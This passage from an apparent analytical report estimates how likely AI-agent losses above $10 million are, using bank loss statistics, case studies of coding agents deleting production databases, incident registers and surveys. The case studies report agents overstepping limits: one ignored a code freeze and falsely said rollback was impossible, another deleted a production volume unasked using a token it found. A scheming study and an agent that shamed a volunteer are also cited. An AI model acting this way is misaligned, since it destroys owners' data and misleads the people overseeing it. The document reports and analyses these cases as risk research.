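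A newer study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), covers cyber events that hit several organisations at once. It finds that a power law plausibly describes events below $1 billion, which it calls "kittens", and uses this to consider catastrophes of $100 billion or more. It excludes losses at a single company on the grounds that insurers have absorbed them easily. Its result is therefore relevant to an outage like CrowdStrike's, but much less relevant to a firm whose own agent deletes its database.

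For the 300 assumed losses, an α of 0.63 gives about 17 losses above $10 million, and an α of 1.18 gives 1.3. If α is in this range and the count of 300 is right, the chance of at least one such loss is between 73% and nearly 100%. The count is less reliable than the estimates of α, because no register of agent losses is complete enough to provide it.

### Why an index of 1 or less has no finite average

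When α is exactly 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the total cost. The 2008 data show this pattern. Losses between €100,000 and €1 million cost €8.1 billion, those between €1 million and €10 million cost €8.8 billion, and those between €10 million and €100 million cost €8.2 billion. Because the power law has no upper end, there is always another range to add, and the average grows without limit. When α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

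Losses above u₀ average u₀ × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. With an α of 1.3 and a u₀ of $100,000, the average is about $433,000. The average grows without limit as α falls towards 1.

No firm can lose an infinite amount, so losses have a maximum in practice, but the average depends on where the forecaster sets that maximum. With an α of 0.7, the average loss is $5.1 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and $10.3 million if the limit is $10 billion. An average of past losses is also unstable, because one new disaster can double it. This instability makes the expected-loss formula unreliable, because the formula multiplies by average severity. The probability of crossing a threshold is still well defined, because it depends on how many losses exceed the threshold, not on how large they are beyond it.

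### Why regulators dropped internal models

Banks that used their own models had to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses from a few years of data. If a bank expects 30 losses a year above €100,000 (an assumed figure), the tail rule gives the size of the single loss it should expect once in a thousand years. That loss is about €280 million with an α of 1.3, €3 billion with an α of 1, and €249 billion with an α of 0.7, which is more than any bank could pay.

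The methods gave very different estimates even on real data. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the 99.9th percentile of losses for all ORX banks together, using two methods that the old rules allowed. A quick analytical formula gave €57 billion, or 5.7% of the banks' gross income in 2017, and the loss distribution approach gave €117 billion, or 11.8%.

Banks also asked their own experts to estimate rare losses, and these estimates had a much thinner tail than the banks' actual losses. In the 2008 survey, the typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in a hundred years and one above €194 million once in a thousand. These figures imply an α of about 2.9, while the actual losses gave about 1. With an α of 1 and the same hundred-year loss, the thousand-year loss would be €880 million. The comparison is rough, because the Basel Committee reported medians across banks and fitted lognormal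 curves to some of the scenarios. Still, it suggests that experts may underestimate the size of the largest losses.

The Basel revision of December 2017 removed internal models from the calculation of operational risk capital. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the spread between their estimates somewhat supports the change. A single formula makes banks easier to compare and saves supervisors from validating each model. Under the Basel Committee standard, capital depends on the volume of a bank's business and, for larger banks, on its average losses over ten years.

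The EU chose to leave past losses out of the capital figure. Its new rules took effect on 1 January 2025, as ORX's *Basel IV finalisation* notes. Supervisors no longer rely on loss records to predict the kind of loss expected once in a thousand years. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that banks above a certain size must still keep ten years of loss data.

The tail rule can still be useful for a ten-million-dollar forecast, even though these models failed. With an α of 1, the bank in the example had to extrapolate from €100,000 to a loss 30,000 times as large. A forecast from $100,000 to $10 million extrapolates by a factor of 100, and the 2008 data include hundreds of losses in that range.

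### Applying the rule to agents

The case for borrowing α from banks is that loss sizes seem to vary less between regions than the number of losses does. In the 2008 survey, Japanese banks had far fewer losses for their size than North American banks, but the Basel Committee found some consistency across regions in how large the losses were. Agents may likewise have their own rate of losses but a distribution of sizes similar to that of banks. The evidence against this is that business lines within banking, such as corporate finance and retail banking, have very different tails.

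The banks also lost most of the money in ways that have little to do with software. Failures to meet obligations to clients, which include mis-selling and market manipulation, made up 52% of the annual total for losses above €20,000. System failures made up 1.2% and averaged about €184,000 each, compared with €866,000 for the client cases. The α of about 1 may therefore describe lawsuits and settlements better than deleted databases. A separate α for system failures would be a better guide, but system failures were few, and the published survey does not break them down by size.

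Leaving out small losses would make the tail look too heavy. Suppose that 300 agent losses exceed $100,000 and three of them exceed $10 million, so the true α is 1. If the press reports all three of the largest but only one in ten of the others, a forecaster will see about 33 losses, three of them above $10 million, and calculate an α of about 0.5. With that value and a complete count of 300, the forecaster would predict about 30 losses above $10 million instead of three. Banks reduce this problem by requiring every loss above €20,000 to be recorded. Agent losses have no equivalent rule, so a forecaster should start counting at a size where most losses become known, even if that leaves fewer cases.

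Having few losses to work from also makes the estimate of α imprecise. The usual estimate has a standard error of roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 30 losses above $100,000 and an estimate of 1, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.64 to 1.36. If firms have 30 such losses a year, the expected number above $10 million is then between 0.06 and 1.6 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is between 6% and 79%. All these inputs are assumed, but 30 well-documented agent losses above $100,000 would already be a good data set.

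The largest losses may also have different causes from the smaller ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a mathematical example with two types of attacker. Most want profit and cause limited damage, but a few want to disrupt shared infrastructure, and their attacks are catastrophic. If 1 in 100 losses comes from the second type, the largest 1% of losses are all catastrophes, and the sizes of the other 99% give no information about them. The paper concludes that estimates based on past cyber incidents are biased, however many incidents are included. The example is about deliberate attacks, but a defect in a widely used AI model could create a similar split between a firm's everyday errors and a failure that affects thousands of firms.

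Access limits can rule out losses above a certain size. If an automatic control prevents an agent from spending more than $1 million, the agent can't lose $10 million through direct spending, but a power law fitted to its small losses will still predict some direct spending losses above that amount. The count of small losses should therefore include only those from agents whose production access would allow a $10 million loss.

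## Databases deleted by coding agents, 2025–2026

Since July 2025, coding agents have deleted the production databases of several small businesses. They had enough access to delete everything their users depended on, in one case within nine seconds. No deletion has a verified loss above $10 million. In three of the four cases below, the owner recovered the data, and in the fourth, a broadcaster denies that AI was to blame.

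### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent still ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin gave no figure for his loss, which was probably small because the app was still an experiment.

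DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the deletion of its course platform's database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the Amazon cloud account that hosted the platform. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

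Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems according to a "state file" listing what already exists. He had left this file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build a second copy. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the state file from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed to finish the cleanup with Terraform's "destroy" command, and Grigorev let it. Because the state file listed the real platform, the command removed everything, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

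The automatic backups also disappeared from Grigorev's account, but Amazon still held a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored data included all of the more than 1.9 million rows in one table. The only cost he published was a better support plan, which added about 10% to his Amazon bill. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop.

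In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said that he had run the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission. He had also agreed to the "destroy" command the agent proposed, and he does not blame the agent. A forecast that excludes actions a person approved would leave out this case. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, goes further and argues that such deletions are failures of the tools, not of the agents. Madden was writing for Prisma, which sells database tools. A forecaster who accepted this argument would count almost no deletions as caused by agents.

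### PocketOS

Pocket, the parent company of PocketOS, is based in Lehi, Utah, and mainly serves luxury car rental businesses, according to TechBuzz News (2026). The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote before he knew whether he would recover the data. Abdelwahab replied for the cloud provider, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

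On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that a login credential did not match the one the system required. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that stores a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

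Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. He claims that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab disputes this and lists narrower kinds of token that Railway already offered, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than managing domains.

The agent sent one command to Railway's API, which deleted the volume holding the production data, along with its backups, in nine seconds. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the API carried it out immediately without requiring confirmation. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

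The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, which let his customers work again, but without the bookings or new accounts from those three months. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected matching the payment records with the old database to take weeks.

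Railway restored the data on Sunday. Crane said its chief executive did so within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The chief executive confirmed this and added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

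### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* due to start on 22 November. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished season. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edited version had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported the agent's task. We also do not know how long the deletion took.

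TV4's explanation changed within a day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first reported a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted independently. By mid-afternoon TV4 had announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. These statements do not quite rule out an agent, because a person might have given one too much access, but the public evidence is not enough to determine whether one was involved.

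Nobody has published a cost. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, Aftonbladet wrote that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to help redo it. If this means 300 to 900 person-days, at an assumed $500 to $1,000 each, redoing the edit would cost $150,000 to $900,000. If it means 300 people must each work for 30 days, the cost would be $4.5 million to $9 million. The first reading seems more natural, and both estimates are below the threshold. The delay adds to the gross loss, but TV4 may earn much of the missing advertising income when the season airs in 2027.

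### How first reports change

In the first three cases, the owner had reason to think the data was permanently lost, but a copy later turned up. Lemkin's only evidence was the agent's claim that a rollback would fail. Grigorev and Crane saw no usable recent backups in their accounts, but their cloud providers had kept copies that the accounts did not show. An owner can therefore honestly report what they see at first and still greatly overstate the permanent loss.

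News outlets and incident registers do not always correct early accounts. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" at PocketOS, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database entry mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Railway found "a more recent backup", which leaves open whether some data is still missing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the data as apparently restored in full, and Abdelwahab states that the customer has all of it. Crane has confirmed the recovery, so it is most likely that all the data was restored.

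The 30-hour outage is also doubtful. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post this is how long he had waited since the deletion for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, so the full stoppage was shorter than 30 hours. Three months of records were still missing for about two days.

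Later reports also made it less clear who was in control. Crane first wrote that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. A commenter on Hacker News quotes a later post in which Crane said the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode, which is meant to limit it to reading until a person approves its plan. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that he was monitoring it at the time. The deletion still counts as an agent's action under the definition used here, because the agent sent the command, but a forecast limited to unsupervised agents might exclude it.

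Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which he treats as a confession. Several of the Hacker News commenters point out that a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the action. Some of them infer that staging and production shared one volume. If they are right, a person's decision about the setup was a necessary cause, and server logs would be better evidence of this than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

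Forecasters can handle most of these revisions by measuring the loss at a fixed later date, such as 90 days after the event. All three recoveries happened within that time. Lawsuits can raise a loss years later, so a forecast that counts legal costs needs a longer period or a rule for estimating unsettled claims.

### What PocketOS may have lost

Crane has not published a figure for the loss, and there is no public count of PocketOS's customers or revenue, so every number in the table is an assumption or follows from one. We know that the records were incomplete for about two days, that the rental firms did emergency manual work, and that Crane spent at least a day on repairs. The nearest guide to the software's price is the *Pricing & Plans* page of a competitor, Car Rental Solutions, which lists a basic reservation system at $69.95 a month. PocketOS sells a wider package, so the table assumes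 a higher price.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental firms affected | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Hours of repair work at PocketOS, at $100 each | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Extra staff hours at each rental firm, at $40 each | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Rentals lost per firm, at $500 profit each | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of firms that cancel their subscription | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Yearly price of a subscription | – | $2,400 | $6,000 |
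| Total loss | $14,000 | $152,000 | $2.75 million |

The total combines the losses of PocketOS and its customers, the rental firms. It includes one year of lost income from cancelled subscriptions and excludes legal fees. In the middle column, PocketOS spends $30,000 on repairs and loses $12,000 in subscriptions, while the rental firms lose $110,000 in staff time and missed rentals. A forecast that counted only losses to the firm running the agent would include just PocketOS's $42,000.

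Even the high estimate is just over a quarter of the $10 million threshold. It assumes that 500 rental firms each lost a full working week because of a two-day gap, so the true figure is probably much lower. The middle estimate, $152,000, would have to be 66 times as large to reach the threshold. If agent losses followed the pattern in the bank records, with a tail index of 1, about one in 66 losses of at least $152,000 would reach $10 million.

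Crane's post gives a dollar figure for only one deletion, from a different case. He reports that an agent's deletion of a content management system cost $57,000, which is less than 1% of $10 million, but he gives no breakdown.

These cases may make deletions look less costly than they are, because people running small operations chose to publish the first three, while large companies have reasons to stay silent. The lack of a verified ten-million-dollar deletion is therefore fairly good evidence that such losses are uncommon, but weak evidence that none has happened.

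### What would bring a deletion to ten million dollars

An agent can delete a database almost immediately, and most of the loss builds up afterwards, while people work without their data. Knight Capital's loss, by contrast, grew until its router stopped trading. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, far too little time for a person to step in, but it would have cost the company about as much if it had taken nine minutes. The loss depends mainly on how many businesses need the data, how much each loses per day, and how many days pass before the data is restored.

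The next table shows how long an interruption would have to last to cost ten million dollars. The first row roughly resembles PocketOS, and all the inputs are assumed.

| Supplier | Customers | Loss per customer per day | Days to reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with small customers | 100 | $500 | 200 |
| Small, with large customers | 100 | $10,000 | 10 |
| Large, with small customers | 10,000 | $500 | 2 |

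A supplier like PocketOS is very unlikely to reach the threshold, because its customers would find other software long before 200 days passed. A supplier with 10,000 similar customers could reach it over a weekend. In practice, the daily loss will vary. It may be low for the first few hours, when staff can work on paper, then rise once orders start to fail, and fall again as people find substitutes.

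Companies that host other companies' software could cause the widest interruptions. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to a preface to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). There is no suggestion that an agent was involved. But an agent with production access at a hosting company could interrupt thousands of businesses at once, whereas Crane's agent could affect only one company's customers.

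A large firm can also pass the threshold without any outside customers. If an interruption costs it $1 million a day in profit that it never recovers, ten days are enough. But large firms are more likely to keep independent backups and to restrict what an agent can delete. The main article by the Pragmatic Engineer describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets in 2024. The fund recovered because it kept a backup with another company. The value of its assets would have been a very poor estimate of its loss, because deleting the records of an investment does not destroy the investment.

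If deleted data is never recovered, the owner must recreate it or do without it, which adds to the loss from the interruption. PocketOS could have rebuilt many bookings from payment records, and Mastiff can edit its raw footage again, so the cost of redoing the work roughly limits the added loss. Grigorev could not have recreated old homework, but the courses were free and little income depended on it. Permanent deletion would be most expensive for a firm whose valuable records exist nowhere else, such as records of unbilled work or the results of a long experiment.

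The chance of a large loss depends heavily on how often deletions are permanent, which we can't estimate well from three recoveries. If half of all deletions were permanent, three in a row would still end in recovery one time in eight. Suppose agents delete 500 production databases a year, and 2% of these belong to firms that would lose at least $10 million if they couldn't recover the data. If 5% of deletions are permanent, we should expect 0.5 such losses a year, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If 25% are permanent, the chance is 92%. All these inputs are assumed, and both results are probably too high because the calculation treats large firms as no better than small ones at recovering data.

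## Incident registers and company surveys as sources for a base rate

The deletions described above became public mostly because the owners of the deleted data chose to write about them. Incident registers draw more widely on news stories, company statements and engineers' complaints about AI failures, while surveys collect answers directly from companies. A forecaster could take a base rate from either source, but they give very different impressions. In some surveys, more than half of companies say that an agent has caused an incident, yet the registers list a cost for very few cases, and those costs are far below ten million dollars.

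### How Cyera counted 188 cases

The count closest to what is needed to forecast ten-million-dollar losses comes from Cyera, a data security company. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which an AI system damaged a company's production systems without an attacker's involvement.

The researchers started with 7,246 records from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI-safety research, the security press and engineers' online discussions of failures. They prompted the language model Claude Opus 4.7 in several steps to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that mattered to companies, including the 188. Those 188 are 2.6% of the records, but this is not a failure rate, because the records count reported problems rather than uses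 of an agent.

Halamish and Tokarev call their records unique and say that they cross-checked them, but they publish no rule for merging two accounts of the same event, so some duplicates may remain. For example, they list three separate incidents in which agents stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000, and these look like three reports of the same incident. Their categories also add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to two categories or because the categories include cases outside the 188. They count 19 cases of financial harm in the text but 10 in the chart.

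Some of their examples would not count as agent losses under the definition used here. One is the leak of Claude Code's source code, which they describe as an agent acting too fast for anyone to catch. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026), by another Cyera author, traces the same leak to a developer's mistake. Eisner's own count, published 12 days later, was 219 relevant incidents in a random sample of 500, or 44%. It includes a laboratory test of an OpenAI model in which no production system was harmed.

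The count is least informative about severity. Halamish and Tokarev sort cases by type of harm and give a dollar amount for only a few. The largest is the $47,000 bill, less than half a percent of the threshold. Eisner adds a case in which a trading agent misread a request for a small transfer and sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. No case that Cyera describes has a verified loss above $10 million, but Cyera has not published a list of all 188. Its examples include a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, for which it gives no cost. The estimates below therefore have to assume that none of the 188 cases passed the threshold.

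Cyera sells products that control which data an AI system can reach, so it benefits if customers believe that agents often cause damage. This gives us reason to suspect that it included marginal cases in its report, but little reason to suspect that it left out a very large loss, since a verified ten-million-dollar loss would have helped it sell those products.

### What other registers count

Human editors decide which events enter the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a person stops an agent just before it wipes a database, editors can record the event, but if the system's own safeguard blocks the command, they usually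 leave it out. They also exclude failures that stay inside testing, and outages without a documented consequence such as a material financial loss.

Editors attach every later article or lawsuit about an event to the same record. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), so counting reports instead of incidents would have given more than four times as many events. Cyera's 7,246 records must either come mostly from other sources or include several reports of the same incident.

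The OECD's monitor is automated and uses only news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models use summaries of news events to label each one an incident, if an AI system led to harm, or a hazard, if it plausibly could have. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. This is a particular problem for large losses because a company may take weeks to work out what a failure cost. The monitor could then count a single loss twice, once from reports of the outage and again from reports of its cost.

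The two databases probably share many news sources, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, so adding their totals would count many events twice. They can also record a broad story as one event. For example, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 698 incidents. The OECD monitor covers that study in a single record, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026).

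Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X for reports of AI "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend, and of related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They collected 3.39 million posts, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and contained a screenshot or a link to a chat. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, where a score of at least 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence of such behaviour and that an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. 895 posts met that threshold. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the team had 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5.

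On a test set of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the scores are reasonably consistent. However, a post can score highly without any financial loss. The top-scoring incident, for example, involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

A register built for agents gives a much smaller count. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records. Most are attacks, reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations. Only 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers only agents that clearly acted against the user's intention, has 44 entries.

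| Register | What one entry represents | Entries | Average per year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | Damage to a company's production systems, no attacker | 188 | 68 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Real harm involving an AI system, no attacker | 87 | 19 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 698 | about 1,700 |
| OECD | News event in which AI caused harm or could have | 10 or 30 a day, in different parts of the same page | 3,650 or 11,000 |

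Even registers with a field for losses lack reliable amounts. Kumar and colleagues included a field for financial loss but left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave a figure. MIT's tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, which helps sort the incidents but does not verify financial losses. The OECD entry for PocketOS lists "Economic/Property" harm without an amount.

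The registers also don't record how much agent activity produced their incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and Kumar and colleagues rule out using their own counts to estimate failure rates. A forecaster can still use elapsed time as a crude measure of exposure.

### Three estimates from no large losses

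Suppose none of Cyera's 188 cases cost more than $10 million. The observed rate would then be zero over 2.75 years, but a forecast of zero would be unreasonable, because losses that happen once every five years on average would often be absent from such a short record.

A common solution is to start with a range of possible rates and use the record to update it. The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting point for this. It gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ, a choice that leads to the same answer whether the forecaster thinks in terms of losses per year or years between losses. For a Poisson model, the average rate after the update is

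(number of events + 0.5) ÷ years observed

With no events, this gives 0.5 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.18 losses a year, which implies a 17% chance of at least one loss in a year under the Poisson formula. Averaging the chance over all the rates that remain plausible, instead of using only the mean rate, lowers it to 14%.

The half event in the formula comes from the prior rather than from Cyera's data, and the estimate depends entirely on it when the record is empty. If the forecaster initially gave every rate equal weight, the formula would add a full event instead, giving a mean rate of 0.36 and a chance of 30%. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumption that none of the 188 cases cost more than $10 million. If one did, the Jeffreys rate would rise to 0.55 and the chance to 42%.

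The rule of three gives an upper limit, rather than a best guess, for the share p of cases that exceed the threshold. The chance that 188 independent cases include none is (1 − p)¹⁸⁸. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 188, or 1.6%, so a larger share would make a record with no large losses quite surprising. At the average of 68 cases a year, a 1.6% share means 1.09 large losses a year and a 66% chance of at least one. So the record is consistent with an annual probability of a large loss anywhere from close to zero to about two in three.

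It might seem that a larger register would tighten this limit, but the number of cases cancels out:

(188 ÷ 2.75) × (3 ÷ 188) = 3 ÷ 2.75 = 1.09

If a register contains no large loss, it gives the same limit for an average year whether it lists 20 cases or 20,000. Cyera's duplicates and doubtful cases therefore have little effect on this estimate. They would matter if the forecaster expected next year's number of cases to differ from the average.

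The third estimate applies the tail rule from the bank records to the small losses. We assume, generously, that each of the 188 cases cost at least $10,000. The $10 million threshold is a thousand times higher, so with a tail index of 1 we expect 0.19 losses above it over the whole period, or 0.07 a year, which gives an annual chance of about 7%. With a heavier tail, an index of 0.7, the annual chance is 42%, but a record of 188 cases would still contain no such loss about 22% of the time. The absence of a loss above $10 million is therefore only weak evidence against a heavy tail, because 188 mostly small incidents are too few to test for one.

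### More agents and missing reports

All three estimates treat the coming year as an average year from the period, but companies used far fewer agents in 2023 than they do now. Let g be next year's exposure divided by the average yearly exposure in the past. For the year after Cyera's count ends, g would be about 3.2 if exposure doubled every year and about 5.8 if it tripled.

The number of cases has risen. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code. If those 27 are part of the 188, up to 161 cases could date from the following six months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed their first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more discussion of the topic is unlikely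 to explain the whole increase. But the agents may simply have been doing more work, which the number of posts doesn't measure.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides self-driving car incidents by the autonomous miles recorded in California. For deepfakes, it uses a proxy for usage based on the popularity of open-source tools. A comparable figure for agents would be the number of runs with production access, but none of these registers tracks it. Losses also may not grow in proportion to use, because the risk per use may fall.

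Missing reports are a reason to raise the estimate. Trout and colleagues describe two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but each failure may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and they suspect that under-reporting is by far the larger bias. Halamish and Tokarev also think, partly from talking to Cyera's customers, that companies disclose only a fraction of their data losses and access failures.

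Let d be the share of large losses that reach the public record with enough detail for someone to recognise them. If d is 25%, then 2.75 years of watching are worth only 0.69 years of complete records. The Jeffreys rate becomes

λ = 0.5 ÷ (2.75 × d) × g

The next table shows how the result changes with g and d. Only the 2.75 years are observed, while the values of g and d and the absence of large losses are assumptions. The last column gives the average over the plausible rates, calculated as 1 − √(2.75d ÷ (2.75d + g)).

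| Growth in exposure (g) | Share of large losses made public (d) | Expected large losses | Chance of at least one, at that rate | Chance after averaging over plausible rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.18 | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.73 | 52% | 36% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.91 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 25% | 3.6 | 97% | 65% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.1 | over 99.9% | 77% |

With plausible corrections, the chance of a large loss is 65%. Multiplying the first estimate by the same corrections gives 97%, but that figure ignores the uncertainty in the original rate, which was based on half an assumed event. The corrections magnify that uncertainty. To reach 95% in the last column, g divided by d would have to be about 1,100, for example because exposure had grown elevenfold and only one large loss in a hundred became public. A near-certain forecast therefore needs evidence from outside this record, such as measured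 failure rates or actual large losses.

Under-reporting matters less if the forecast concerns a publicly reported loss. The register already measures the rate at which large losses become public, so the forecaster should not divide by d unless they expect disclosure to change. With fivefold growth, the third row applies, and the chance is 40% to 60%.

Choosing a value for d is hard. Companies can keep a $5,000 mistake quiet more easily than a $10 million one, especially if the law requires them to disclose it, so d is probably higher for large losses than for agent incidents in general. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that companies described in filings with the US securities regulator, but could not determine whether an incident missing from those filings had cost nothing or had caused an undisclosed loss. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation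 AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the unreported share grows, which seems to reflect the uncertainty here better than a single corrected number would.

Reporting lag has a similar effect, and growth makes it worse. Banks took an average of 435 days to discover a loss and enter it in their accounts. If exposure tripled every year, about three-quarters of all agent activity in Cyera's period took place in its last 435 days. If large agent losses took as long to emerge as the banks' losses, most would still have been hidden in May 2026. People notice a deleted database at once, but they may take longer to notice that an agent is corrupting invoices. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for lag by estimating how long reports usually take and scaling up the most recent counts. This doesn't help when the count of large losses is zero, because any multiple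 of zero is zero.

### What companies tell surveys

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an industry body's survey, found that 65% of organisations had at least one incident related to an AI agent in the past year. Reported effects included data exposure (61%) and operational disruption (43%). Token Security, which sells tools for managing the digital identities of software such as agents, commissioned the survey.

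Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the AI security company Zenity, asked about security incidents involving an agent and got a lower figure, 47%. In the same survey, 53% of organisations said an agent had exceeded its intended permissions. The two surveys' incident questions sound alike, but the results, 65% and 47%, differ by 18 percentage points. Different wording may explain much of the gap, since an agent that takes down a website has caused an incident but not necessarily a security incident. The samples may also have differed.

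*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a survey from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems. Over half of the firms surveyed said an agent had gone "rogue" and affected the business or its customers. Respondents could reasonably apply that word to anything from a wrong email to a deleted database. The sponsors of all three surveys sell products for managing or securing AI, so they gain if buyers think incidents are common. A broad definition of an incident is enough to produce a high percentage, even if the sponsor falsifies nothing.

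The accounting firm EY reports an average of $4.4 million in AI-related losses. This appears to be the total per affected company, not the cost of one event, so a company could reach it through 44 separate losses of $100,000. "AI-related" also covers much more than losses caused by agents, and could include a fine for a biased hiring tool. The figure cannot be compared with a ten-million-dollar threshold for a single event, and multiplying it by a number of incidents would count the same money many times.

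The survey percentages are consistent with the nearly empty public record. Suppose that 10,000 firms use agents and that incidents follow a Poisson model with the same rate at every firm. If 65% of firms have at least one incident a year, the average is 1.05 per firm, or about 10,500 incidents in total. Even if all 188 of Cyera's cases had happened in one year, they would make up less than 2% of that total. Such a low share is plausible because employees answering an anonymous survey can report events that their firm would never announce, and most of these events are probably too minor to interest a reporter.

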